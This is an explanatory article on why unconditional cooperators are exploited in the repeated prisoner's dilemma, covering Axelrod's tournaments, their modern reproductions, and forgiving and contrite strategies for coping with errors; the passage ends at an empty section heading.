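# Why always-cooperative agents get exploited, and how to design robust conditional cooperation

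## The prisoner's dilemma and why always cooperating loses

Conditional cooperation is cooperation that depends on how others behave. A supplier who delivers only while the customer keeps paying is a conditional cooperator, while one who delivers regardless of payment is an unconditional cooperator. Economists, biologists and computer scientists compare the two mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game simple enough to show exactly how much unconditional cooperators lose and when a conditional rule does better.

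### A single encounter

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so a player who defects gets T instead of R against a cooperator, and P instead of S against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, which game theorists call strict dominance. But if both players reason this way, each gets P when they could have had R.

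A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player is doing. Two choices that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by changing alone. When the prisoner's dilemma is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle into the equilibrium, but the two often cooperated. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

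The arithmetic is easier in the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by c and raises the partner's by a larger amount, b, while defecting changes neither. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) note in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that these payoffs satisfy R + P = T + S, so a player gains the same amount, c, by defecting whatever the partner does.

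In a large population whose members meet at random and play once, the chance of meeting a cooperator is x, the share of cooperators in the population. A defector therefore earns bx on average, while a cooperator earns bx − c. Defectors earn c more at every value of x, even when cooperators make up 99% of the population.

What happens next depends on how payoffs change behaviour. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, which García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, set out as follows: a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. Here the average is (b − c)x, so the share of cooperators changes at the rate

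dx/dt = x[(bx − c) − (b − c)x] = −c·x(1 − x).

This is negative whenever both types are present. With c = 1, a population that starts with 99% cooperators has only 1% after about nine units of time. The average payoff falls from nearly b − c to nearly zero. Selection favours defectors throughout, even though everyone's payoff falls, including theirs. The equation applies even if nobody is rational. It fits animals that reproduce according to their payoffs and, roughly, people who copy whoever is doing well.

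Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable, their version of equilibrium, if a population that uses it can resist any rare alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits the idea to John Maynard Smith, in 1972. Formally, residents must earn more against each other than a newcomer earns against them; if those two payoffs tie, residents must earn more against the newcomer than newcomers earn against each other. In the one-shot game, defection is stable because a lone cooperator earns −c against defectors, who earn 0 against each other. Cooperation is not stable because a lone defector earns b against cooperators, who earn b − c against each other.

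### Repeated encounters

Suppose instead that the same two players meet repeatedly. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. A strategy now specifies what to do after every possible history of play.

The open ending matters because if both players know that round 100 is the last, defecting in that round has no later consequences, so both defect. Nothing done in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly ignore this argument, called backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma reports that behaviour in long games of fixed length differs little from behaviour in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. Backward induction relies on the strong assumption that each player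 is certain the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain too.

Three strategies are enough to show the effect of repetition. ALLC always cooperates, ALLD always defects, and tit for tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Let b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. The table gives the expected total payoff for the strategy on the left.

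| | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| TFT | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| ALLD | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose two players meet for ten rounds, and each act of cooperation takes 1 point from the cooperator and gives the other player 3. A player who always cooperates (ALLC) loses 10 points against one who always defects (ALLD), who gains 30. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates with ALLD only in the first round, so it loses 1 point and ALLD gains 3. Two TFT players cooperate throughout and each gain 2 points a round, or 20 in total.

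Repeating the game does not help ALLC. In a population of ALLC and ALLD, with x again the share of cooperators, ALLC earns 30x − 10 and ALLD earns 30x, ten times their one-shot payoffs. Because ALLC cooperates no matter what its partner does, defecting now doesn't reduce the partner's future payoffs, so the partner has no reason to cooperate.

Against TFT, defection has a price. A player who always defects against TFT earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who cooperates throughout earns (b − c)/(1 − δ). TFT therefore resists ALLD when

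(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b.

In the example, the threshold is 1/3 and δ is 0.9, well above it. The same condition covers every possible invader, not just ALLD. TFT responds only to its partner's last move, so each time the partner cooperates, the game returns to its starting position. The best reply to TFT must therefore be to always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating earns (b − δc)/(1 − δ²), about 11 in the example, which is also less than the cooperative total exactly when δ > c/b.

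In a population of TFT players, no invader earns more than TFT, but ALLC earns exactly as much, so TFT is not strictly evolutionarily stable. ALLC can spread by chance, which can then let defectors invade.

Getting started is harder than staying put. One TFT player among defectors earns −1 where they earn 0, so ALLD resists it. If TFT has a share y of a population otherwise made up of ALLD, it earns 20y − (1 − y) and ALLD earns 3y. TFT comes out ahead when 21y − 1 > 3y, that is, when y > 1/18. For other values the threshold is

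y > c(1 − δ) / [δ(b − c)].

A little under 6% of the population is enough here. Under the replicator dynamics, TFT takes over above this share and dies out below it. The threshold depends heavily on how long relationships last. At δ = 0.5, with two rounds on average, TFT needs half the population, and at δ = 0.99 it needs about one player in 200. Clustering also helps a little. A few TFT players among defectors do better than the defectors around them if more than 1/21 of their encounters are with each other.

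TFT is still not the best strategy against all players. Always defecting is the best reply to players who ignore history, and always cooperating is the best reply to players who answer a single defection by defecting forever. TFT's reputation rests largely on its success in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where the results depended on which other strategies entered. A three-strategy table also makes cooperation look more successful than it is. García and Traulsen simulated this same game, with one point added to every payoff, and found a modest but visible drop in cooperation when they included every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move.

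Before any of the tournaments, the biologist Robert Trivers made an evolutionary case for reciprocity in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). His model showed how natural selection can work against cheaters, individuals that accept help and do not return it. He applied it to fish that clean parasites off other fish, to the warning cries of birds, and to humans. He argued that human emotions such as gratitude, guilt, suspicion and moral indignation evolved to regulate the exchange, in part by helping people detect cheats and stop helping them. TFT also depends on detection, because a player must be able to recognise its partner and tell what that partner did last time. In the table above, players are given both pieces of information.

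### The folk theorem

Two TFT players are in equilibrium, and so are two ALLD players, but there are many other equilibria. The general result is called the "folk theorem" because game theorists passed it around long before anyone published it. Under this theorem, if the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. In the donation game, a player can always guarantee 0 by defecting.

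The idea of the proof is that the players follow the agreed pattern, and if either departs from it, both defect for ever. Nash had described this rule, now usually called grim trigger, in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. The mathematician Robert Aumann later made the study of such games rigorous. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Popular information* on the 2005 economics prize, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, credits him with showing that peaceful cooperation is often an equilibrium in repeated games.

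Full cooperation is often an equilibrium of the repeated game, but never the only one. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ, since nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Unequal arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round and Bob only in every other round, starting with the first. With the numbers above, Ann can expect about 5.8 and Bob about 24.7, whereas full cooperation would give them 20 each. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, Ann can get at most 3 immediately and nothing afterwards by departing, so she stays. Bob has even less reason to depart. Ann therefore cooperates twice as often as Bob, even though she is rational and would retaliate if he broke the pattern.

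The theorem shows which arrangements could last, but not which of them the players will reach. This matters to a designer because making an agent's cooperation conditional rules out the worst results of ALLC, but doesn't guarantee that cooperation will start or that the terms will be even.

### Three senses of "exploitable"

People who call an agent exploitable may mean different failures, and an agent can be safe from one but vulnerable to another.

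The simplest sense of losing is losing to a given defector in a single match. When a partner switches from always cooperating to always defecting, the total for always cooperating (ALLC) drops by 30, from 20 to −10, and the total for tit-for-tat (TFT) drops by 21, from 20 to −1. These drops understate the difference between the two strategies, because nearly all of TFT's loss is the end of mutual cooperation, which no strategy can save if the partner is set on defecting. Compared with the 0 that two defectors earn, ALLC is down 10 and TFT is down 1. The strategies differ even more in their effect on the partner, whose total rises from 20 to 30 against ALLC after the switch but falls from 20 to 3 against TFT.

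A strategy can lose every match against invaders and still survive in a population, because its survival depends on what it earns across all its matches. TFT never outscores its partner, but it resists invasion by ALLD because it earns 20 against another TFT player, while an invading ALLD player earns 3. ALLD never loses a match and resists any lone invader, but a population of ALLD players earns nothing. An agent designed only to avoid losing matches and resist invasion could therefore defect forever, so any sensible test must also count what the agent earns with partners who are willing to cooperate.

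The last sense concerns partners that learn, which have no fixed strategy but try different actions and repeat those that raise their payoff. Against ALLC, every defection brings the learner an extra 1 and no later loss, so ALLC in effect trains it to defect. Against TFT, a single defection also brings an extra 1, but if the learner then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round, which happens with probability 0.9. The expected net loss is 1.7. (The general condition for a net loss is δb > c, the same threshold as before.) To learn to cooperate from this, the learner has to connect the loss with its defection a round earlier. A learner that considers only the immediate payoff learns to defect against TFT as well, and ends up with 3 instead of the 20 it could have had by cooperating.

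## Axelrod's tournaments, 1980 to 1984

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, compared a much wider range of strategies by asking other people to supply them. For the tournament reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he invited mainly game theory experts to submit computer programs for playing the repeated game. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists.

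Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against Random, which cooperated half the time. Entrants knew the length in advance. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, whereas in the donation game the two gains are equal. R also exceeds the average of T and S, so two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Axelrod ran the whole contest five times to reduce the effect of chance and ranked the programs by average points per match. Two players who always cooperate get 600 points each per match, and two who always defect get 200. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, TFT, which was the simplest program and averaged 504 points.

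### How TFT won without winning a match

TFT did not outscore any partner, and it never can. It defects only in the round after its partner has defected, so by the end of a match the partner has defected either as often as TFT or once more. One extra defection puts the partner T − S, or 5 points, ahead, so TFT either draws a match or loses it by 5 points.

The record of a program called Joss shows why narrowly losing a match can be a good result. Joss played TFT, except that one time in ten it defected after its partner had cooperated. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) prints one of its matches against TFT. Joss defected unprovoked in round 6, TFT retaliated in round 7, Joss retaliated in round 8, and the two continued to alternate. Joss made another unprovoked defection in round 25, after which both sides defected for the rest of the match. Joss won 241 to 236, though each could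 have scored 600. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full score table, in which Joss beat at least ten of its fourteen partners but finished twelfth. The paper also reports essentially no correlation between matches won and points scored across all the programs.

Axelrod calls a program nice if it is never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended on their scores against the remaining programs. Of these, Downing affected that order most. It kept running estimates of how often its partner cooperated after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected. If the two estimates were close, it treated its own moves as having no effect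 and defected.

Downing initially treated its partner as unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Against TFT, it soon learned that it scored more by cooperating than by defecting, and TFT finished with 597 points. Friedman, a grim trigger program, scored 207 against Downing, because once Friedman had started retaliating, nothing Downing did could restore its cooperation. Downing is an early example of a partner that learns, and teaching it to cooperate took both retaliation and forgiveness.

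Axelrod thought that even the experts' programs were not forgiving enough. Tit for two tats, the sample program he had mailed to entrants, defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, and it would have won if anyone had submitted it.

### Probing for players that would not retaliate

Axelrod then circulated his analysis and called for new entries. He published the results in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Entrants from six countries submitted 62 programs, and Random brought the total to 63. Most of the submissions came from computer hobbyists, one of them ten years old. To stop programs from defecting at the end, Axelrod told entrants only that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last. Anatol Rapoport entered TFT again, the only person to do so, and it won again.

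The entrants had all read the same report but drew different lessons from it. Many concluded that they should be nice and forgiving. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, and the biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats. Others concluded that if everyone else would be forgiving, they could exploit it.

Tester, by David Gladstein, defects in the first round. If its partner ever defects, Tester cooperates in the next round and plays TFT from then on. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then defects in every other round. Because it never defects twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliates. Once the alternation begins, Tester averages 4 points a round and tit for two tats averages 1.5, as ALLC would. Against TFT, which defects in the second round, Tester switches to cooperation, and both cooperate from the third round on. Each ends up with one point less than if both had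 cooperated from the start.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer waited longer, cooperating for the first one or two dozen rounds before trying a single unprovoked defection. If the partner did not retaliate, it defected more often. As long as Tranquilizer averaged at least 2.25 points a round, it never defected twice in a row or in more than a quarter of rounds. When it defects in a quarter of rounds against a partner that always cooperates, the partner averages 2.25 points a round and Tranquilizer averages 3.5.

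Tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament, came 24th in the second. The programs that exploited it did worse, with Tranquilizer 27th and Tester 46th, because enough other programs retaliated that probing lowered their scores. Nice programs still did better overall, taking all but one of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen.

From the two tournaments Axelrod drew five pieces of advice:

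- Be nice, which avoids needless trouble.
- Be provocable, meaning quick to retaliate, so that the other side stops trying.
- Be forgiving, so that cooperation can resume.
- Don't be envious of a partner who scores more.
- Be simple enough for the partner to work out what you are doing.

ALLC satisfies every item but provocability. Lacking that one, it leaves a program like Tester with no reason to stop.

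### What happens when the victims run out

A program might score highly by exploiting bad programs that nobody would use again. To check for this, Axelrod simulated a long series of further tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank according to its score. The update rule was the discrete-time replicator dynamics, under which a program that scored twice as much as another had its share multiplied by twice as large a factor.

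By the fiftieth generation the bottom third of the programs had almost vanished. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew along with TFT for about two hundred generations by exploiting other programs. As those programs became scarce, Harrington's score fell, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too. TFT held the largest share throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

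Axelrod also built six hypothetical tournaments by exaggerating the influence of different kinds of entry, and TFT won five and came second in the other. The simulation and the hypothetical tournaments are decent checks, but both reuse the same 63 programs. No new programs enter the simulation, so exploiters decline once the programs they exploit have died out. Harrington might have lasted if new exploitable programs had kept arriving, as new customers do in many markets.

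### Rerunning the second tournament

For decades nobody could test how much of this was luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) noted in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that, of the well-known tournaments, only Axelrod's second had its full source code available. In response, they wrote Axelrod-Python, a free software library. Anyone can add a strategy to it, along with tests to confirm that the strategy plays as described. The library held over 130 strategies at the time and has since grown to more than 200.

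*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the original entries. The team made the old Fortran code run on modern compilers and had a software library call each program directly, so nobody had to guess what an entrant had meant. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. His paper lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308), but the reported average implies that the fifth was 156. The team ran the tournament 25,000 times with these five lengths.

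TFT won about 63% of the reruns. Another 31% went to k42r, a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third. It plays much like TFT but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its partner looks random or hostile, and if so it switches to defecting. Harrington's program won about 2%. TFT was therefore the most likely winner, but with other random numbers Axelrod could easily have announced a different one, which would have made it harder to advise people to keep their strategies simple.

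Most programs finished within three places of their original rank. Among the top programs, only Champion moved further, dropping from second to twelfth. The surviving code fails to reset a counter between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected this but could not tell whether the error had affected the 1980 results.

On average the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds, and only those near the bottom of the rankings cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants knew that TFT had won before and had written programs to cooperate with it, which made TFT hard to displace from first place. When the team added new programs from the library, one to four at a time, in every possible combination, TFT still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments.

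TFT lost its lead when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped by mistake, because one accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation. Cooperation across the field fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, compared with 70% for TFT, and k42r came tenth, still ahead of TFT. Knight and colleagues say this test is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have built in more forgiveness if Axelrod had warned them about errors.

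### Larger fields and revised advice

When the team entered the original programs alongside the whole library, for a total of 272 strategies, the best original program, k42r, finished sixteenth even without noise. Computer-trained strategies took eleven of the top sixteen places.

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes the training, which used an evolutionary algorithm for most of the strategies. The algorithm typically played 40 candidates against the library, kept the best ten, replaced the rest with altered and recombined copies of those ten, and repeated this for 500 generations. The winner among the 272 is a lookup table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the partner's first two moves and both players' last two. In an earlier field of 176 strategies, TFT did not win any of 50,000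 tournaments.

The trained strategies never defect first, and they cooperate with other strong players. Their advantage comes from playing weak ones. Harper and colleagues say they retaliate quickly against poor performers and exploit strategies that try defecting. If so, ALLC should be safe from them, because it never defects. The trained strategies also win relatively few matches. The lookup table beat about 48 of its opponents, while ALLD beat about 162 of 175 and still missed the top fifteen on points.

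In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper looked for what successful strategies have in common. They took 195 strategies from the library and ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection of 3 to 195 of them, with and without noise and with fixed or uncertain lengths. No strategy did well across all the tournaments. Their advice, which the 2025 reproduction adopts, differs from Axelrod's on several points.

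| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Be nice | Be nice if there is no noise, or if matches are long |
| Return both cooperation and defection | Do so, but be quicker to retaliate in short matches and more generous in noisy ones |
| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Adapt to the field, and cooperate about as much as its average member |

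"Be a little envious" only partly reverses Axelrod's advice not to be envious. The winners behaved somewhat like extortion strategies, which try to outscore every partner, but they did so less consistently. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the winners took extra points from weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Strategies that tried to extort from everybody did poorly because they could not settle into cooperation with a strong partner.

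There are two limits on how far a designer can trust this list. The trained strategies had practised against much of the library they then competed in, so their success is partly due to familiarity. The case for envy also depends on a steady supply of weak opponents, which Harrington ran out of. The trained strategies might survive such a shortage better than Harrington did because they cooperate with one another, but these tournaments don't test whether they would, since each one starts with a fresh field.

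### The ranking depends on who enters

Which program wins also depends on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues kept the scores from Axelrod's first tournament but split the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. They worked through all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. TFT won 11% of the time. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30%, helped by a 5-point margin over TFT, which is what defecting in both of the last two rounds would produce. But the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. These results support niceness as a general lesson much better than they support TFT as the best program.

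Entrants can also gain an advantage by submitting many programs that work together. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* how a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs in a 2004 tournament marking the anniversary of Axelrod's. The programs recognised one another by their moves and colluded to raise the score of a chosen member, and Southampton took the top three places.

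Axelrod found that a weighted sum of a program's scores against just five of the others accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall results in the second tournament. In the reproduction, the figure was 96%. Tester and Tranquilizer were both among the five, so the tournament largely measured how a program handled being probed. Among programs that never defect first, ALLC scores 3 points in every round, exactly as TFT does, so a designer who tests an agent only against such partners cannot tell which of the two strategies it follows.

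## Mistakes, forgiveness and apology, from 1985

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they had chosen and saw correctly what their partner had done. Real partners can make mistakes in both, which game theorists call noise. In an error of action, a player means to cooperate but defects, as when a supplier's parcel goes missing. In an error of perception, a player cooperates but the partner sees a defection, as when a clerk loses the receipt and the customer blames a supplier who did deliver. TFT copes badly with both kinds of error, and it lost first place when researchers reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% rate of errors of action. Theorists have looked for sturdier rules since the mid-1980s, but whatever makes an agent quicker to forgive a mistake can also make it easier to exploit.

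### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Ann and Bob both play TFT, and Ann defects by accident in round 4. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| Bob | C | C | D | C | D | C |

Each player copies the other's last move, so a single defection passes back and forth between them. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

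A second mistake can end this exchange or make it worse. In round 9 Ann is due to cooperate and Bob to defect. If Bob slips and cooperates, both have cooperated and peace returns. If Ann slips and defects, both have defected, and they go on defecting until a third mistake puts them back into alternation. Every slip during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to alternation, while a slip during alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the others. Over a very long match the pair therefore spends half its rounds alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the resulting average as

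(R + S + T + P)/4,

which is 2.25 with Axelrod's payoffs. Two players who tossed coins would do just as well.

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula. Rarer mistakes start fewer quarrels but also end fewer, so lowering the error rate only delays the damage. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the pair's first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and at 0.1% after about 500. Pairs that meet for ten rounds will usually avoid the damage, but pairs that meet for thousands will not. This is a problem because long relationships are where TFT otherwise does best.

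### Forgiving some defections

The simplest fix is to leave some defections unpunished. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that TFT's performance drops sharply even with arbitrarily low noise, and that a little unconditional generosity restores it. The version that became standard, generous TFT, always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability q after its partner defects. If q is 1/3, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so one accidental defection leads to two more on average before cooperation resumes.

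A higher q ends quarrels sooner, so why not forgive nearly everything? Consider a partner in a very long match with a generous TFT player. By defecting once, the partner gains T − R. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the partner, who has gone back to cooperating, then gets S instead of R. The expected loss is (1 − q)(R − S), so a single defection does not pay as long as

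q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The partner could instead defect in every round. It would get T whenever the generous player forgave and P otherwise, an average of qT + (1 − q)P. That is no better than R as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The limit on safe forgiveness is the smaller of the two values, which are 1/3 and 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), a review of this literature, reports the same limit of 1/3 from 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. At q = 0.4, a partner who defects every other round averages 3.1 points, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Tester used this pattern against tit for two tats. Above 1/2, even a partner who always defects does better than it would by cooperating.

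In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, which also follows from the equilibrium conditions that LaPorte and colleagues set out. With b = 3 and c = 1, generous TFT can forgive up to two defections in three. Exactly at this limit, the partner earns b − c a round whatever it does. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers. Because cooperating and defecting bring the same reward against an equalizer, a partner that learns from its payoffs would not learn to prefer either. A designer who wants to teach cooperation should therefore set forgiveness some way below the limit.

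Molander added that generosity need not expose a player to exploitation, which is correct if exploitation means that the partner scores more by defecting than by cooperating. But a player who always defects (ALLD) still does better against generous TFT than against plain TFT. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and q = 1/3, generous TFT loses 4 points over a match against ALLD and ALLD gains 12, whereas plain TFT loses 1 and ALLD gains 3.

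That loss matters most when defectors are common. In their 1992 simulation, Nowak and Sigmund started with 99 randomly chosen strategies, each defined by its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected, and added one close to TFT. All began with equal shares of the population, which then grew or shrank according to their payoffs. Strategies close to ALLD spread at first by exploiting the more forgiving ones. Once the forgiving strategies had dwindled, the defectors mostly met one another or TFT, and TFT spread. With the defectors gone, a strategy close to generous TFT replaced it because it lost less to accidents. Brembs notes that the defectors would not have been beaten back without something close to TFT in the starting population.

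### Win-stay, lose-shift

A strategy can end a cycle of retaliation by forgiving at random, or by reacting to its own results as well as to the partner's move. Win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund called Pavlov, repeats its last move after getting one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and switches after P or S. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

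If Ann and Bob both play this way and Ann defects by accident, she gets T and defects again. Bob gets S and switches to defecting. Both now get P, so both switch back to cooperating, two rounds after the accident.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, tested strategies that could respond differently to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. As Brembs describes the design, each of 40 simulations began with a population that cooperated half the time regardless of what had happened, and a new, randomly chosen strategy arrived about once every hundred generations. In more than 80% of the runs, a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift took over. In one run, defectors dominated until about generation 92,000, when a strategy close to TFT invaded and soon gave way to generous TFT. More forgiving strategies then drifted in, which let defectors return.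 TFT invaded again, but this time a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift followed it and lasted until the simulation stopped at ten million generations.

Nowak and Sigmund credit win-stay, lose-shift with two advantages over TFT, correcting mistakes and exploiting unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against ALLC, it gets T, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting. This keeps ALLC from spreading in a population of win-stay, lose-shift players. However, a designer might not want an agent that keeps exploiting a partner merely because its first defection succeeded.

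The strategy's weakness is that its retaliation lasts only one round. Someone who defects against it and then joins in the round of mutual defection gets T followed by P, after which cooperation resumes. To deter this, two rounds of cooperation must be worth more. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for evolutionary stability as

T + δP < R + δR.

Axelrod's payoffs narrowly fail this condition. T + P and 2R both equal 6, so any chance that the match will end makes defecting the better choice. In an endless donation game, the condition requires the benefit to be at least twice the cost, whereas TFT needs only a benefit greater than the cost.

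An agent that always defects (ALLD) does even better. After being exploited, win-stay, lose-shift defects, gets P, switches to cooperating, and is exploited again, so ALLD gets T in every second round. In the ten-round example, win-stay, lose-shift loses about 5.3 points and ALLD gains 15.8. With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD averages 3 points a round against win-stay, lose-shift, the same as each of two cooperators gets. Brembs points out that a small change, such as cooperating after mutual defection 99.5% of the time instead of always, makes win-stay, lose-shift stable against ALLD.

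In *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*, Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) studied how far the success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs. They took the sixteen strategies that respond in a fixed way to the previous round, apart from rare errors, and tried to invade every stable population with every other strategy. This was more systematic than simulations with random mutants can be. Win-stay, lose-shift succeeded across a wide range of payoffs, but as the temptation to defect grew, many other strategies succeeded too.

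### Accepting retaliation

Both of these repairs treat the two players alike after an accident, even though only one player caused it. In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule that tracks who was at fault. It gives each player a good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the player was provoked, meaning that the player was in good standing and the partner was not. A player following this rule, known as contrite tit for tat, starts by cooperating and defects only when provoked.

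Ann's accidental defection in round 4 puts her in bad standing. Bob defects in round 5 but keeps his good standing because she provoked him. Ann cooperates in the same round, which restores hers. Both are now in good standing, so they cooperate in round 6. Plain TFT goes wrong here because Ann would defect in round 6, treating Bob's retaliation as a fresh offence.

Contrition also splits the loss from a mistake more fairly than win-stay, lose-shift does. With Axelrod's payoffs, Ann and Bob would each have scored 6 points in rounds 4 and 5 if Ann hadn't slipped. If both play contrite TFT, each scores 5, because Ann gets 5 points and Bob 0 in round 4, and the reverse happens in round 5. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, Ann still scores 6 and Bob scores 1, so the whole loss falls on Bob.

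Sugden showed that contrite TFT is evolutionarily stable when errors of action are rare but do happen. Mistakes help make it stable by breaking the tie in payoffs that otherwise lets ALLC spread by chance, a point the anthropologist Robert Boyd developed in 1989. When Ann defects by mistake, a contrite Bob retaliates and gets T, while an unconditional cooperator in his place would get only R. The unconditional cooperator earns slightly less, so selection works against it. Mistakes don't protect TFT in this way, because a TFT player who has just suffered a retaliation would do better to let it pass than to strike back. TFT is therefore not the best reply to itself once mistakes occur.

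Boerlijst and colleagues tested whether contrition would evolve from scratch by simulating strategies that could respond to both moves and standing. Each simulation started with a population of ALLD, introduced random mutants, and flipped about one move in a thousand. With a high temptation to defect (T = 5.5, the other payoffs as in Axelrod's tournaments), 79 of 100 simulations ended in contrite TFT or mixtures of close variants. The other 21 ended in a related strategy, Remorse, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when it is itself in bad standing. With a low temptation (T = 3.5), 71 simulations ended in contrite TFT and its variants, and 20 in win-stay, lose-shift and its variants. In the remaining nine, the population settled on a strategy that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

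These numbers somewhat overstate contrition's advantage. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute its lead over Remorse to its having more close variants that do about equally well, which makes it easier for evolution to find. More importantly, they built the rules of standing into the simulation, so every player already agreed on what counted as a justified defection, and only the use of that information evolved. A player also can't work out standing from a limited memory of past moves. In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who started it is in bad standing, and the start may be further back than either player remembers. An agent that plays contrite TFT therefore has to keep a record of standing from round to round.

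In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod used tournaments, ecological simulations and theory to compare all three repairs. They report that generous TFT is highly effective among players that have not adapted to noise. Among players that have adapted, contrite TFT is even more effective because it restores cooperation quickly.

A match between a contrite player and plain TFT suggests why. If the contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts TFT's retaliation and cooperation resumes. If TFT defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, TFT copies the retaliation, and the contrite player treats that as an unprovoked defection. The two then alternate defections, as two TFT players would. Contrition therefore repairs only a player's own mistakes and leaves the partner to repair the rest. Generosity works whichever player made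 the mistake, so it is more useful among strategies that were designed without errors in mind.

### When the players disagree about what happened

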